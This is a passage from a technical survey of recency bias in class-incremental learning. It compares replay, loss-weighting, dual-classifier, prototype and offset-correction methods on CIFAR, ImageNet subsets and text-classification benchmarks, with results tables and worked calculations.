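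| Method | CIFAR-100, 1,000 exemplars | CIFAR-100, 5,000 exemplars | CIFAR-10, 1,000 exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 16.5% | 20.4% | 46.9% |
| SS-IL | 21.1% | 22.3% | 47.7% |
| ER-ACE | 23.0% | 27.7% | 58.6% |

Five times as many exemplars improved ER-ACE by 4.7 points and SS-IL by only 1.2. We would expect this if SS-IL can't use exemplars to learn the difference between old and new classes. But the two methods also differ in their use of distillation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax.

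SS-IL was much stronger in its original setting, with 100 passes through each task. Each task's classes do eventually compete with older ones. For example, cows become an old class when the next session begins, and their exemplars then share a softmax with those of cats. Only the latest task's classes have not yet been trained against older ones in this way.

Wen and colleagues also tested LODE, which splits the loss on new images into two parts, one for distinguishing new classes from each other and one for distinguishing them from old classes, and can give the second part a lower weight. It reached 24.4% on CIFAR-100 with 1,000 exemplars and 29.0% with 5,000, slightly more than ER-ACE. Some competition between new and old classes on new images can therefore help if it is weak enough.

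Class means helped less after ER-ACE than after ordinary experience replay. On Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes, Wen and colleagues replaced the last layer with class means, using 1,000 exemplars. Accuracy rose from 14.2% to 18.9% for experience replay, but only from 20.5% to 21.9% for ER-ACE. ER-ACE's asymmetric loss had probably already removed much of the error that class means correct.

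Researchers still add these methods to replay. In *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning*, Khawand and Colliaux (2026) combined a different optimiser with the labels trick, separated softmax and class means.

### Temporal-Adjusted Loss: weakening the push

The losses above either include a class in the softmax or leave it out. The Temporal-Adjusted Loss (TAL), which Ma and Zhu proposed in 2026, keeps every class but varies its weight. They designed it to address their finding that recall is lower for older classes even when exemplar numbers are equal. For an image of class $y$, the loss is

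$$\ell_{\text{TAL}} = \log\Big(1+\alpha\sum_{k\neq y}w(Q_k)\,e^{z_k-z_y}\Big),\qquad w(Q_k)=\left(\frac{Q_k}{Q_{\max}}\right)^{r}.$$

$Q_k$ measures how much of the recent training data belonged to class $k$, and $Q_{\max}=\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ is its upper limit. A class with few recent images has a small weight, so images of other classes push its logit down less. The exponent $r$ sets how quickly the weight falls as $Q_k$ falls.

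The method doesn't have to store the history of the training data, because it can update $Q_k$ after every image:

$$Q_k \leftarrow \begin{cases}\lambda\,(Q_k+1) & \text{if the image belongs to class } k,\\ \lambda\,\big(Q_k-w(Q_k)\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Subtracting $w(Q_k)$ instead of 1 keeps $Q_k$ from falling below zero. Ma and Zhu choose $\alpha$ so that $\alpha w(Q_k)$ is 1 for every class when the data are balanced and well mixed. TAL is then the same as ordinary cross-entropy.

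With 100 classes, $\lambda = 0.995$ and $r = 1$, both $Q_{\max}$ and $\alpha$ are 199, so $\alpha w(Q_k)$ equals $Q_k$. In the tenth CIFAR-100 task with a memory of 2,000, each new class makes up 7.1% of the training images and each old class 0.32%. If the images arrive in random order, $Q_k$ settles at an average of about 7.4 for a new class and 0.32 for an old one. With these multipliers, the cow photograph in the earlier table would lower the cat logit by 0.18 instead of 0.53, and the horse logit by 0.55 instead of 0.07.

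The two multipliers differ by a factor of about 23, almost the same as the class-frequency ratio of 22.5. After the start of a session, TAL with these settings therefore mainly corrects for class frequency, much like the logit adjustment that Huang and colleagues apply during training. The timing of a class's images matters mostly at the start, when the previous task's classes still have a high $Q_k$. That difference halves about every 69 updates.

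If a class has no exemplars, its $Q_k$ shrinks by 1% per update. The class gradually drops out of the loss, which then approaches cross-entropy over the current classes.

Ma and Zhu added TAL to five methods with 20 exemplars per class and ran each version five times. The largest gain was for iCaRL on 100 ImageNet classes split into ten tasks, where final accuracy rose from 24.4% to 32.8%. The other four methods, which expand the network as classes arrive, gained 1.3 to 2.5 points on the same test. On CIFAR-100, iCaRL gained 2.0 points and the others gained 1.2 to 3.5.

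They scored iCaRL by class means, so its gain must come from better features or more representative means, not from better levels in the last layer. A plot of features from five classes also showed less mixing between early classes and others. The result is good evidence that the loss affects more than the last layer, but weaker evidence that it corrects recency bias in the scores.

TAL raised the recall of most old classes and slightly lowered that of new ones. The exponent $r$ controls this trade-off. With experience replay on CIFAR-100, final accuracy was 42.4% with cross-entropy and 47.6% with TAL at $r = 1$. At $r = 5$, it was between 36.9% and 38.9%, depending on $\lambda$, so protecting old classes too strongly was worse than using cross-entropy. In one setting, TAL also lowered the recall of classes 80 to 89, the most recent of the old classes.

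### Two last layers on the same features

Wen and colleagues avoid the choice between competition and protection by training two last layers on the same features. The stream classifier learns from new images, and the buffer classifier learns only from exemplars. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^{\text{new}}_{\text{stream}} + \rho\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{exemplars}}_{\text{stream}} + (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{exemplars}}_{\text{buffer}} .$$

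Both classifiers use cosines and include all classes in their softmax. A cow photograph therefore still pushes the cat logit down in the stream classifier, but the buffer classifier's weights never train on that photograph. The separation is complete when $\rho = 0$, while larger values also let the stream classifier learn from exemplars. At test time, the method classifies by class means instead of either classifier, so the two classifiers affect predictions only through the features they help to train.

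Wen and colleagues tested the effect on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes, with 1,000 exemplars. They compared ordinary replay with the dual-classifier version, using class means for both, and left out two other parts of their method that pass information between the classifiers. The test set had 1,000 images per class, so if predictions were spread evenly, the last two classes, deer and aeroplane, would together receive 2,000.

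| | Ordinary replay | Two classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of deer | 1,581 | 1,516 |
| Predictions of aeroplane | 1,351 | 888 |
| Both new classes | 2,932 | 2,404 |
| Deer classified correctly | 591 | 570 |
| Aeroplanes classified correctly | 748 | 568 |
| Accuracy over all classes | 58.2% | 58.8% |

The excess over 2,000 fell from 932 to 404, but accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, because the network recognised about 260 more images of the old classes and 201 fewer of the new ones. Recall rose sharply for some old classes, from 24.2% to 35.2% for cats and from 29.9% to 43.2% for dogs.

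Almost all of the reduction was in predictions of aeroplane, which ended below its even share of 1,000. Predictions of deer hardly changed, so the remaining excess comes from one class and not from a general preference for the latest task. Deer may be easy to confuse with the other animals in CIFAR-10. A different class order might produce a different pattern, and Wen and colleagues show only one matrix for each version.

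The ordinary network classified by class means but still over-predicted the new classes by almost half. So removing the trained last layer doesn't always remove the bias, and here the remaining bias must come from the features or the estimated means. This network also had no cosine normalisation, so some of the improvement may come from adding it rather than from the second classifier.

The complete method, BOIL, adds the two parts missing from this test. After every step, it replaces 1% of the buffer classifier's weights with those of the stream classifier. It also trains the stream classifier's weight vectors to lie close to the features of exemplars from their own class and far from those of other classes. On Mini-ImageNet with 1,000 exemplars, BOIL reached 23.9%, compared with 23.2% without the weight transfer between classifiers and 18.1% with a single ordinary classifier.

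### Correction without stored examples

A learner that may not keep old images can't replay them or recompute class means. It can still keep a summary of each class's features and use it to train the last layer. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PASS++*, store the mean $\mu_k$ of every class at the end of its session. During later sessions, they draw artificial features around it:

$$\tilde z_k = \mu_k + s\,e .$$

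Here $e$ is random noise drawn from a normal distribution, and $s$ sets its scale. The last layer trains on these artificial old features together with real features of new images, so it again receives updates that raise the scores of old classes. The learner can choose how many artificial features to draw.

Zhu and colleagues calculate the scale from the classes in the first task:

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{|C^1|\,d}\sum_{k\in C^1}\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_k),$$

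where $d$ is the number of features and $\Sigma_k$ is the covariance matrix of class $k$, which describes how its features vary together. This is the average variance of a single feature. They found that the scale changed little in later tasks, so they keep the first value.

Using one number for all classes and directions describes the spread of the features only roughly. If a class has a variance of 4 along one feature and 0 along another, the formula gives its artificial features a variance of 2 along both. Storing the full covariance matrix would preserve the shape of the spread, but with 512 features it takes 131,328 distinct numbers per class, while the mean takes 512.

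The larger problem is that the stored means become stale, because training on new classes changes the features that the network computes for old images. Suppose the stored mean for cats is (2, 0) and cow photographs have features around (0, 2). A last layer trained on equal numbers of both puts the boundary halfway between them. If the features of real cat photographs have moved to (1, 1.5), they fall on the cow side. Balanced training doesn't prevent this error, because it used cat features that the network no longer produces. Classifying by the nearest stored mean would fail in the same way, since (1, 1.5) is closer to (0, 2) than to (2, 0).

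Artificial features can't prevent this movement, because they enter the network at the last layer and never pass through the layers that compute features from images. PASS++ instead limits it by distillation and by training on rotated images. The method turns each training image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treats every rotation of a class as a separate class, so a task of ten classes becomes one of 40. The network then has to learn more varied features, which later tasks may be able to use without changing them. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a network that distinguishes sofas from chairs by their legs. This feature is useless for distinguishing chairs from desks, so the next task may erase it, whereas features for shape and texture could be used for both tasks.

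Freezing the features would keep the stored means accurate, but new classes would have to rely on features learned for other classes. Zhu and colleagues report that PASS++, which stores no old images, performs comparably with leading methods that do.

A learner could also try to update its stored means by passing the current images through the network before and after a session, measuring how far their features moved, and shifting the old means accordingly. This works only if the old classes' features moved in the same way as those of the new images near them, which the learner can't check without old images.

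## How much of the lost accuracy is bias: comparisons before and after correction

Researchers usually judge a correction for recency bias by how much it raises accuracy. But accuracy also depends on the features, the exemplars and the training schedule, so a more accurate network isn't necessarily less biased. To find out how much accuracy is lost to the bias, researchers can compare each network's accuracy with the bias that remains in its confusion matrix, or apply the same correction to every network and see which differences in accuracy disappear.

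### Accuracy and visible bias

Masana and colleagues compared six methods on CIFAR-100, split into five tasks of 20 classes each, using a 32-layer ResNet and 2,000 exemplars. The accuracies are averages over ten runs, and the last column summarises the confusion matrices.

| Method | Final accuracy | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with exemplars | 40.9% | Clear, towards recent tasks |
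| iCaRL | 43.5% | Mostly gone |
| IL2M | 45.6% | Mostly gone, but more errors between tasks than iCaRL |
| BiC | 45.7% | Towards older tasks |
| LUCIR | 47.3% | Gradual, towards recent tasks |
| EEIL | 47.6% | Reduced, but still towards recent tasks |

EEIL and LUCIR were the most accurate methods and still had a visible bias. iCaRL, IL2M and BiC dealt with the bias better but were about 2 to 4 points less accurate.

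Both results can be true because a small bias lowers accuracy only slightly. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of old and new images and, for each image, we subtract the highest old logit from the highest new one. Suppose this difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −1 for old images and +1 for new ones. A network that predicts a new class whenever the difference is above zero puts 84.1% of images in the right group. If all new logits are 0.5 too high, the network predicts new classes for 62% of images instead of 50%, but accuracy falls by only 2.9 points because the gains on new images partly offset the losses on old ones. If the new logits are 1 too high, accuracy falls by 10.3 points. A network with better features can therefore be more accurate than a balanced one even if some bias remains.

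Over-correction also reduces accuracy. In this example, lowering the new logits by 0.5 too much would reduce accuracy by the same 2.9 points. Masana and colleagues suspect that BiC over-corrects because it fits its two parameters to a small pool of images.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the setting. With ten tasks, BiC reached 42.9% and EEIL 42.1% when herding chose the exemplars, but with random exemplars EEIL reached 40.8% and BiC 39.9%. In another test, Masana and colleagues compared four methods on 100 ImageNet classes, using five kinds of network. BiC was the most accurate on three and iCaRL on the other two. The comparison is weak evidence about which correction is best, but it shows that accuracy does not reliably indicate how much bias is left.

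### One offset for every network

In October 2026, Deng and colleagues published a more direct test. They give every trained network the same minimal correction and then compare the networks again. The correction, a task-level offset, adds one number $b$ to the logits of all classes in the latest task.

To choose $b$, they use the probability that the network gives to the latest task as a whole. For an image $x$, let

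$$d(x) = \log\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{latest}} e^{z_c(x)} \;-\; \log\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{earlier}} e^{z_c(x)} .$$

The probability of the latest task is then $\sigma(d(x))$, where $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. The offset is the value of $b$ for which

$$\text{the average of } \sigma\big(d(x)+b\big) \text{ over the fitting images} = \pi ,$$

where $\pi$ is the latest task's true share of those images, or 10% after ten equal tasks. Suppose there are only two fitting images, one old and one new, with $d = -1$ and $d = 3$. The network gives the latest task probabilities of 0.27 and 0.95, which average 0.61, although its share is 0.5. With $b = -1$, the probabilities become 0.12 and 0.88, and the average is 0.5. The calculation uses the share of the latest task but not the label of any single image.

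The offset doesn't change the order of classes within the latest task or among the earlier ones. In the identity $J = C - X$, it therefore leaves $C$, the accuracy with the task given, unchanged and can change accuracy only through $X$, the errors between tasks. If an accuracy gap between two networks disappears once each has its own offset, the gap came from the level of the latest task's scores. Any gap that remains must have another cause, such as a difference in how well the networks tell classes apart.

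Deng and colleagues mainly tested DER++ on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks. Before training, they set aside 20 images per class. They fitted $b$ on five of these from each class (500 in total) and used the test images only for scoring. In this experiment, they trained each version with the same eight random seeds, so paired networks had the same class order, starting weights and order of training images. They counted two versions as equally accurate only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely within one percentage point of zero. This margin is strict, since the accuracy of DER++ had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.7 points between seeds in the main experiments.

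### Which stored logits matter

DER++ stores a logit for every class with each image, including classes that the network hasn't learned yet. Deng and colleagues altered these logits in three ways:

- They deleted the matching for classes learned after the image was stored, so nothing held those logits at their old level.
- They kept this matching but replaced every one of those stored logits with −2.
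- They left those logits alone and moved the logits of already known classes around within each task. If wolf, fox and motorcycle had logits of 3, 1 and −1 on a tiger photograph, they became −1, 3 and 1. The tiger logit stayed in place, and so did the total probability of each task.

The table gives the accuracy lost compared with ordinary DER++, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Change to the stored logits | Loss before the offset | Loss after the offset |
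|---|---|---|
| Later-learned classes deleted | 14.9 (13.8 to 16.0) | 1.8 (0.7 to 2.8) |
| Later-learned classes set to −2 | 0.2 (−0.5 to 0.9) | 0.3 (−0.1 to 0.8) |
| Known classes moved around | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.1) | 4.0 (3.5 to 4.5) |

The offset, a single number, recovered 13.1 of the 14.9 points of accuracy lost by deletion, or about 88%. In a larger run with 20 seeds, deletion lowered accuracy on older tasks by 17.8 points and raised it on the latest task by 8.9, as we would expect if deletion strengthened recency bias. A constant worked as well as the stored values, which suggests that matching helps mainly by keeping the scores of newer classes low on old images.

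Rearranging the known classes' logits did a different kind of damage by teaching the network wrong similarities, for example that a tiger looks more like a fox than a wolf. The network's accuracy when told the task fell by 12.4 points. These errors are within a task, so no offset can correct them.

With the task given, the network that didn't match the newer classes' scores was 5.0 points more accurate than ordinary DER++. When Deng and colleagues fitted a separate offset for every task, it also became the more accurate of the two overall, by 2.4 to 3.0 points in three versions of ResNet. Matching those scores thus helped the network choose the right task but made it somewhat worse at choosing the class within that task.

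The remaining 1.8-point loss varies between networks. With a single offset, the loss from deletion was 1.8 points on the 18-layer ResNet, −1.6 on a 32-layer one and −0.6 on a narrower 18-layer one (a negative loss means that deletion helped). The loss from moving logits around was much more consistent, at 4.0, 4.2 and 3.2 points on the same networks.

### Replay methods after the offset

Deng and colleagues also used the offset to compare four replay methods on CIFAR-100. They trained all four on the same schedule with a memory of 500 images, over 32 seeds. For this comparison, they fitted each offset on four fifths of the test images and scored the remaining fifth, in rotation.

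| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Lead over ER before | Lead over ER after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER (plain replay) | 21.8% | 36.0% | – | – |
| ER-ACE | 34.6% | 36.3% | 12.8 | 0.3 |
| DER | 35.2% | 40.9% | 13.5 | 4.8 |
| DER++ | 37.0% | 41.7% | 15.2 | 5.7 |

ER-ACE seemed almost as good as DER before correction, but afterward it was no better than plain replay, within a margin of one point. ER-ACE keeps new images from lowering the scores of old classes during training. Under this schedule, adding a single offset to plain replay after training had nearly the same effect on accuracy. The offset improved ER-ACE by only 1.7 points, so its training had already removed most of the error that an offset can fix.

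The result may not hold in online learning, the setting for which Caccia and colleagues designed ER-ACE. The networks here made 50 passes over each task's data. In online learning they make only one, and the sudden change in features that ER-ACE prevents may matter more.

After correction, DER and DER++ still had leads of about five points over plain replay. Using a separate offset for each task changed these leads by less than half a point. DER and DER++ were also more accurate than plain replay when the task was given, by 2.9 and 3.4 points, so replaying logits must improve more than the balance between the latest task and the rest.

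For plain replay, the offset raised accuracy by 14.2 points, a gain of about two thirds over its original accuracy. The corrected network still misclassified 64% of the test images, and DER++ misclassified 58%. Under these conditions, an unbalanced latest task was a large source of error, but most errors had other causes.

### Limits of the offset test

These experiments used only ResNets and two image sets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The last layer had an output for every class from the start, whereas many methods add outputs as classes arrive. The finding that a constant can replace stored logits did not hold for X-DER, an extension of DER that updates the stored logits for newer classes once the network has learned them. When Deng and colleagues replaced those updated logits with their average, accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

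Fitting the offset also requires knowing the latest task's share of the test images. Deng and colleagues reweighted the test set so that the latest task made up 30% of it instead of 10%, but kept the offset fitted for 10%. The offset then lowered every network's accuracy by 1.8 to 2.4 points. At a share of 50%, the drop was 6.1 to 7.6 points. If new classes are more common in use, some preference for them is correct, and removing it lowers accuracy.

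This offset would also be hard to use in practice, because it is fitted on 500 images, including five from every old class, and the whole memory holds only 500. Deng and colleagues therefore present it as a way to diagnose networks, not to train them.

### Does matching old outputs cause the bias?

Gao and colleagues claim that strict matching of old logits leads to recency bias, but they studied a different kind of matching from the one that helps in DER++. They mainly analysed Learning without Forgetting, which compares the old classes' outputs on new images. In the example of cats and cows, it matches the cat and dog outputs on a photograph of a cow. The matching that Deng and colleagues deleted concerns the cow score on a stored photograph of a cat. Keeping that score low directly counters recency bias, which the distillation term in Learning without Forgetting doesn't do.

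The measurements are therefore compatible unless we read Gao and colleagues' claim as a general rule about logits. Matching raw logits on old images clearly reduced the bias in DER++, which would conflict with such a rule.

Another experiment by Deng and colleagues suggests that what the old network has learned about the classes matters more than how strictly the new network must match it. They trained a teacher on half of the CIFAR-100 classes and then trained students on 50 labelled images from each of the 100 classes. Some students were also trained to match the total probability that the teacher gave to each half. The teacher had not been trained on the second half, so its totals were badly wrong for images from those classes. Matching them lowered accuracy by 9.7 points before an offset was applied and by 0.1 points after. Once the teacher had trained on all classes for a single pass,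 matching its totals no longer lowered accuracy. Matching the teacher's probabilities within each half raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points with either teacher, both before and after the offset.

*Adapt Your Teacher* (2023) also found that an outdated teacher contributes to recency bias. When the teacher could adapt during the new task, the task confusion matrix after ten CIFAR-100 tasks showed less bias. The paper's hypothesis is that a lower distillation loss leads to smaller updates, which keep the logits of different tasks closer in size.

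Gao and colleagues added their standardised distillation to methods that already correct the bias, rather than fitting an offset. After five tasks on CIFAR-100, they report that final accuracy rose from 48.2% to 58.6% for BiC and from 53.9% to 57.1% for weight aligning. If the existing corrections had removed all the bias, these gains would have to come from better separation between classes. On 100 ImageNet classes, however, BiC lost 0.5 points and weight aligning gained 0.8. They used a single class order, so differences this small could easily change with another order.

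### What remains after correction

Inter-task confusion is a plausible cause of the remaining errors. Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues tried to measure its share of them in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning* (2021). A cross-task feature helps distinguish classes from different tasks, such as a cat from a cow.

One experiment compared two versions of replay on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks. The first version used one softmax over all classes, and the second used a separate softmax for each task, so its training didn't reward features that distinguish classes from different tasks. In both versions, the features were then frozen and the last layer was retrained on equal numbers of images per class to remove recency bias. The table shows final accuracy.

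| Images kept per old class | Softmax over all classes | Separate softmax per task |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.1% | 20.1% |
| 10 | 31.5% | 27.4% |
| 20 | 40.6% | 34.8% |
| All | 66.8% | 56.6% |

With all images available, training for cross-task features raised accuracy by 10.2 points. Replay with 20 exemplars per class already gained 5.8 of those points, so better cross-task features might add another four or five. But accuracy with 20 exemplars per class was 26 points lower than with all images, so by this estimate about 22 points of the gap have other causes. With only five exemplars per class, training over all classes gave no advantage.

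Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues suggest that much of the 22 points comes from a lack of transfer: tasks can't improve each other's features as they do in joint training. As they stored more images, accuracy also rose when the network was given each image's task, which supports this view. But the last layer also had more images to learn from, and Lanzillotta and colleagues found that a few exemplars often aren't enough to place its boundaries correctly. Part of the 22 points may therefore come from the last layer, and retraining it on 20 exemplars per class may not remove all the recency bias.

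Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues also argue that forgetting isn't the main cause of the decline in accuracy. The usual measure of forgetting also counts accuracy that old tasks lose only because there are more classes to choose from. Their alternative, cumulative forgetting, avoids this by testing the network after each new task on images from the first $k$ tasks, with only those $k$ tasks' classes as options. With 20 exemplars per class, average forgetting was 28.8 points by the usual measure and 0.4 by theirs.

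This shows that much of the usual measure reflects a harder problem rather than lost knowledge. But cumulative forgetting can't detect recency bias, because it excludes the newer classes from the possible answers. It can also be low for a network that never classified the old classes well and so has little to forget.

How much a correction can help also depends on how different the tasks are. Masana and colleagues trained networks on six collections of photographs in turn (flowers, indoor scenes, birds, cars, aircraft and human actions), keeping five exemplars per class. Methods that correct recency bias had no clear advantage, and no method clearly beat fine-tuning with exemplars. They attribute this to inter-task confusion and to large changes in weights and features, but they inferred these causes from accuracy rather than measuring them separately.

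Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Task Confusion in Dynamic Expansion Architectures for Class Incremental Learning*, studied networks that add capacity for each new task, which makes forgetting much easier to limit. They found that these networks still learn the differences between tasks poorly and still give some priority to the latest classes. They treat these as separate faults, each of which lowers accuracy.

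### How class order affects comparisons

Differences of a few points between methods may also depend on which classes come first. Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Lie of the Average*, presented at ICLR 2026, measured the effect on a problem small enough to test completely. They took six classes and divided them into three tasks of two, which gives

$$\frac{6!}{(2!)^3} = 90$$

possible orders. They trained each method on all 90 and compared the results with those from three orders based on commonly used random seeds. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy for classes from CIFAR-100. DER here is a method that expands the network, not Dark Experience Replay, and HidePrompt and EASE use pretrained networks.

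| Method | All 90 orders | Three usual orders |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | 12.5% to 39.0% | 26.2% to 27.5% |
| DER (expanding network) | 16.8% to 45.5% | 24.2% to 34.2% |
| iCaRL | 36.3% to 53.3% | 43.0% to 43.0% |
| HidePrompt | 72.5% to 91.2% | 79.7% to 90.7% |
| EASE | 95.3% to 95.8% | 95.5% to 95.5% |

In the three usual orders, elastic weight consolidation appears to have a better worst case than DER, but across the full set of orders DER's worst case is better. iCaRL's accuracy was the same in all three usual orders but varied by 17 points across the full set.

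Three random orders will usually miss the extremes, so they are bound to make a method look more stable than it is. The average is less of a problem than Lai and colleagues suggest. They calculate that 100 classes would require about 20,000 random orders to estimate average accuracy to within 10 points with 95% confidence. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, guarantees the same precision with

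$$\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 0.1^2} \approx 185$$

orders, however many orders are possible. In practice far fewer would do, since accuracies rarely spread over the whole range from 0 to 100%. The experiment with six classes probably also exaggerates the effect of order, because each task has only two classes and one unusual class can matter a great deal. Sun and colleagues, who used all 100 classes, found a range of about five points over five task orders.

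Researchers can cancel much of the effect of class order by testing competing methods on the same orders, as Masana and colleagues and Deng and colleagues did. With a standard deviation of about 1.4 points between seeds, an unpaired comparison of eight runs per method would have a 90% confidence interval of roughly ±1.2 points, which is too wide to show that two methods are equal to within one point. With pairing, the difference after correction between ordinary DER++ and the version with a constant had an interval from about 0 to 0.7 points.

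Lai and colleagues also looked at what makes a class order hard. For most methods, accuracy was lower when similar classes, such as apples and pears, were in the same task and successive tasks had little in common. We would expect the opposite if inter-task confusion were the main problem, because a network that learns apples and pears in separate tasks has less chance to compare them. They attribute the result to dissimilar tasks forcing larger changes in the weights. They report only accuracy, so we can't tell whether recency bias is also stronger in these orders.

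One proposed method uses how similar the class names are in meaning to choose an order that should be easy and one that should be hard, then tests both along with a random order. The resulting range of accuracies was usually closer to the true range than the one from three random orders. For elastic weight consolidation, the method matched the true lowest accuracy, 12.5%, but the highest it found was 28.2%, well below the true 39.0%.

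### How averages can mislead

An average can also hide changes that go in opposite directions. When Deng and colleagues deleted the matching for newer classes, accuracy fell by about 15 points on average but rose on the latest task. The average doesn't show that rise, which is the clearest sign of recency bias in those figures.

Averaging accuracy over the whole sequence can reverse a result. Gao and colleagues report that, after ten tasks on CIFAR-100, standardised distillation raised the final accuracy of weight aligning from 48.2% to 52.6% but lowered its average over all stages from 62.2% to 60.4%. *Defying Imbalanced Forgetting in Class Incremental Learning* reports large differences in accuracy between classes of the same old task, which average incremental accuracy does not show.

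## Whether the bias appears with pre-trained models, few examples and other kinds of data

Most of the experiments so far trained an image network from scratch on classes with equal numbers of images. When these conditions change, the bias towards new classes often persists, but it can weaken, or the model can instead favour the oldest classes or a catch-all class for everything else.

### Pre-trained vision transformers

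A network pre-trained on many images already has features that distinguish many of the classes it will learn later. To preserve these features, researchers usually freeze most of the network and train a small addition. This can be a few learned vectors added to the input (prompt tuning), small extra layers (adapters), or the product of two thin matrices added to a large weight matrix (a low-rank update). For a 768-by-768 weight matrix, a rank-4 update trains 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824.

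The pre-trained vision transformers on which Chen and colleagues tested ARC also showed the bias, so robust features do not remove it. Since Lanzillotta and colleagues found hardly any deep forgetting in pre-trained networks, the remaining errors probably come mostly from the last layer.

The bias can arise whether tasks share prompts or each has its own. Shared prompts tend to overfit the newest task, and the network then assigns images of old classes to new ones, according to *Information-Theoretic Decoupled Prompt Tuning for Continual Learning* (2026). Separate prompts avoid this, but the network then has to choose the right prompt for every image. Huang, An and colleagues (2025) point out in *PrePrompt* that this choice can itself favour recent classes, because no old data are available to calibrate the older classifiers.

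*GLAM* (2025), which merges low-rank updates from different tasks, corrects the last layer after each task. It freezes the features and retrains that layer for five passes on 128 artificial feature vectors per class. Like PASS++, it draws these vectors around stored class means, but with a separate variance for each feature. *LCA* (2026) addresses a different fault, which can arise when a method merges networks adapted to different tasks. The separately trained last-layer weights may no longer fit the merged features, and accuracy on earlier tasks can then fall sharply even if the scores don't favour new classes in general.

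These accounts explain why a method includes a correction, but they are weaker evidence of bias than a count of predictions. *GLAM* says only that the last layer "may" become biased. Chen and colleagues still provide the best measurements here. ARC raised accuracy much less than corrections did in many networks trained from scratch. However, the methods and memory sizes also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training.

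### Language models that learn text classes

Zheng, Qiu and Ma (2023), in *Learn or Recall?*, found a very strong bias in language models. In one test, they fine-tuned pre-trained models on CLINC150, a set of digital assistant requests sorted into 150 classes, which they split into 15 tasks of ten classes. The models learned one task after another, with no old texts stored. Accuracy fell from about 98% after the first task to about 10% after the last, close to the 6.7% that a model can reach by predicting only the last ten classes.

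They then froze the models and trained a new last layer on all 15 tasks. For Pythia-410m, which has 410 million parameters, this layer reached 91.1%, the same as a last layer trained before the sequence began. The features were therefore good enough from the start and fine-tuning didn't spoil them, so the result doesn't show that the model learned and retained the classes. On FewRel, where the classes are relations between people, places and things in a sentence, the same test gave 52.2% before the sequence and 77.4% after it, so the features improved even though the model's own last layer forgot.

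New classes had much larger logits than old ones, but their weight vectors were not longer. In BERT-large, another pre-trained model, the vectors of newer classes were somewhat shorter. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared the direction of each weight vector with the average features of every class, just after the model learned the class and again after later tasks. The vectors of old classes had moved far from their original positions.

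Zheng and colleagues found that the feature vectors of different texts all point in similar directions, which may explain this result. A training step lowers the old classes' scores most on inputs whose features resemble those of the training examples, so training on new requests should lower those scores on almost all requests. They didn't test this explanation separately.

They tested which parts of the model have to stay frozen. The table shows final accuracy on CLINC150 for Pythia-410m without stored texts. "Warm-up" means that they trained the whole model on the first task before freezing it.

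| Parts kept fixed | Last layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cosine | 6.0% |
| Pre-trained model | Cosine | 6.1% |
| Old classes' weight vectors | Cosine | 64.3% |
| Both | Cosine | 62.7% |
| Both, after warm-up | Cosine | 76.0% |
| Both, after warm-up | Ordinary | 19.1% |

Freezing the pre-trained model alone had almost no effect, so stable features are not enough. Freezing the old weight vectors raised accuracy by 58 points. But with an ordinary last layer, accuracy was only 19.1% even when both were frozen. In that test, the old logits could no longer fall, but the new ones could still grow too large because there were no old texts in training to limit them. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the length of the new weight vectors, which does not affect the output of a cosine layer.

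Accuracy rose to 84.5% when the last layer had outputs for all future classes from the start. Training on the first task then lowered the scores of those future classes on that task's texts, much as in the networks that Deng and colleagues studied. This setup requires knowing the number of classes in advance.

*Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (2025) studied sequences in which classes can return in later tasks. It also found a strong recency bias in the last layer, and freezing the weights of classes absent from the current task removed much of that bias. This freezing helped far less in the image networks of Masana and colleagues, whose frozen features came from a first task of only ten classes. Freezing the weights therefore probably helps most when the features already suit the later classes.

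### Few-shot learning and the bias towards base classes

In few-shot class-incremental learning, the first task has many images, but each later class has only a few. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2022) tested this setting on the bird photographs of CUB-200 in *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning by Sampling Multi-Phase Tasks*. The network first learned 100 base classes, then ten tasks of ten new classes each, with five images per new class.

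After the last task, the fine-tuned model mostly predicted that task's classes, and its accuracy was 8.5%. iCaRL reached 21.2% and its confusion matrix had a clearer diagonal, but it was also biased towards new classes. Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor results of such methods to overfitting, in which training on a few images quickly damages features that the network learned from many.

A third method, Decoupled-Cosine, trains the features on the base classes and then freezes them. For each new class, it averages the features of the five images and uses the result as the class's weight vector. It classifies an image by the cosine similarity between its features and each weight vector. Its final accuracy was 49.3% overall, 71.5% on the base classes and 28.8% on later ones. Accuracy on the base classes had been 75.5% just after the first task, so it fell only four points while the number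 of possible answers doubled.

Both directions of the bias fit the class-frequency account if we count only the images used in the current session. Base classes have more images than later ones overall, but fine-tuning on later tasks uses none of those images, so it pushes the base-class scores down. Decoupled-Cosine doesn't train on new images, so it doesn't lower those scores. The base classes then have an advantage because the features were trained to distinguish them and their weight vectors are based on many more images.

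A simplified calculation shows why the number of images matters. Suppose the true mean of a class has length one, and its images scatter around that mean in many directions with a total variance of one. The expected squared length of an average of $n$ images is $1 + 1/n$, because some of the scatter remains. The cosine between this average and a new image of the class is then about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\,(1+1/n)}} .$$

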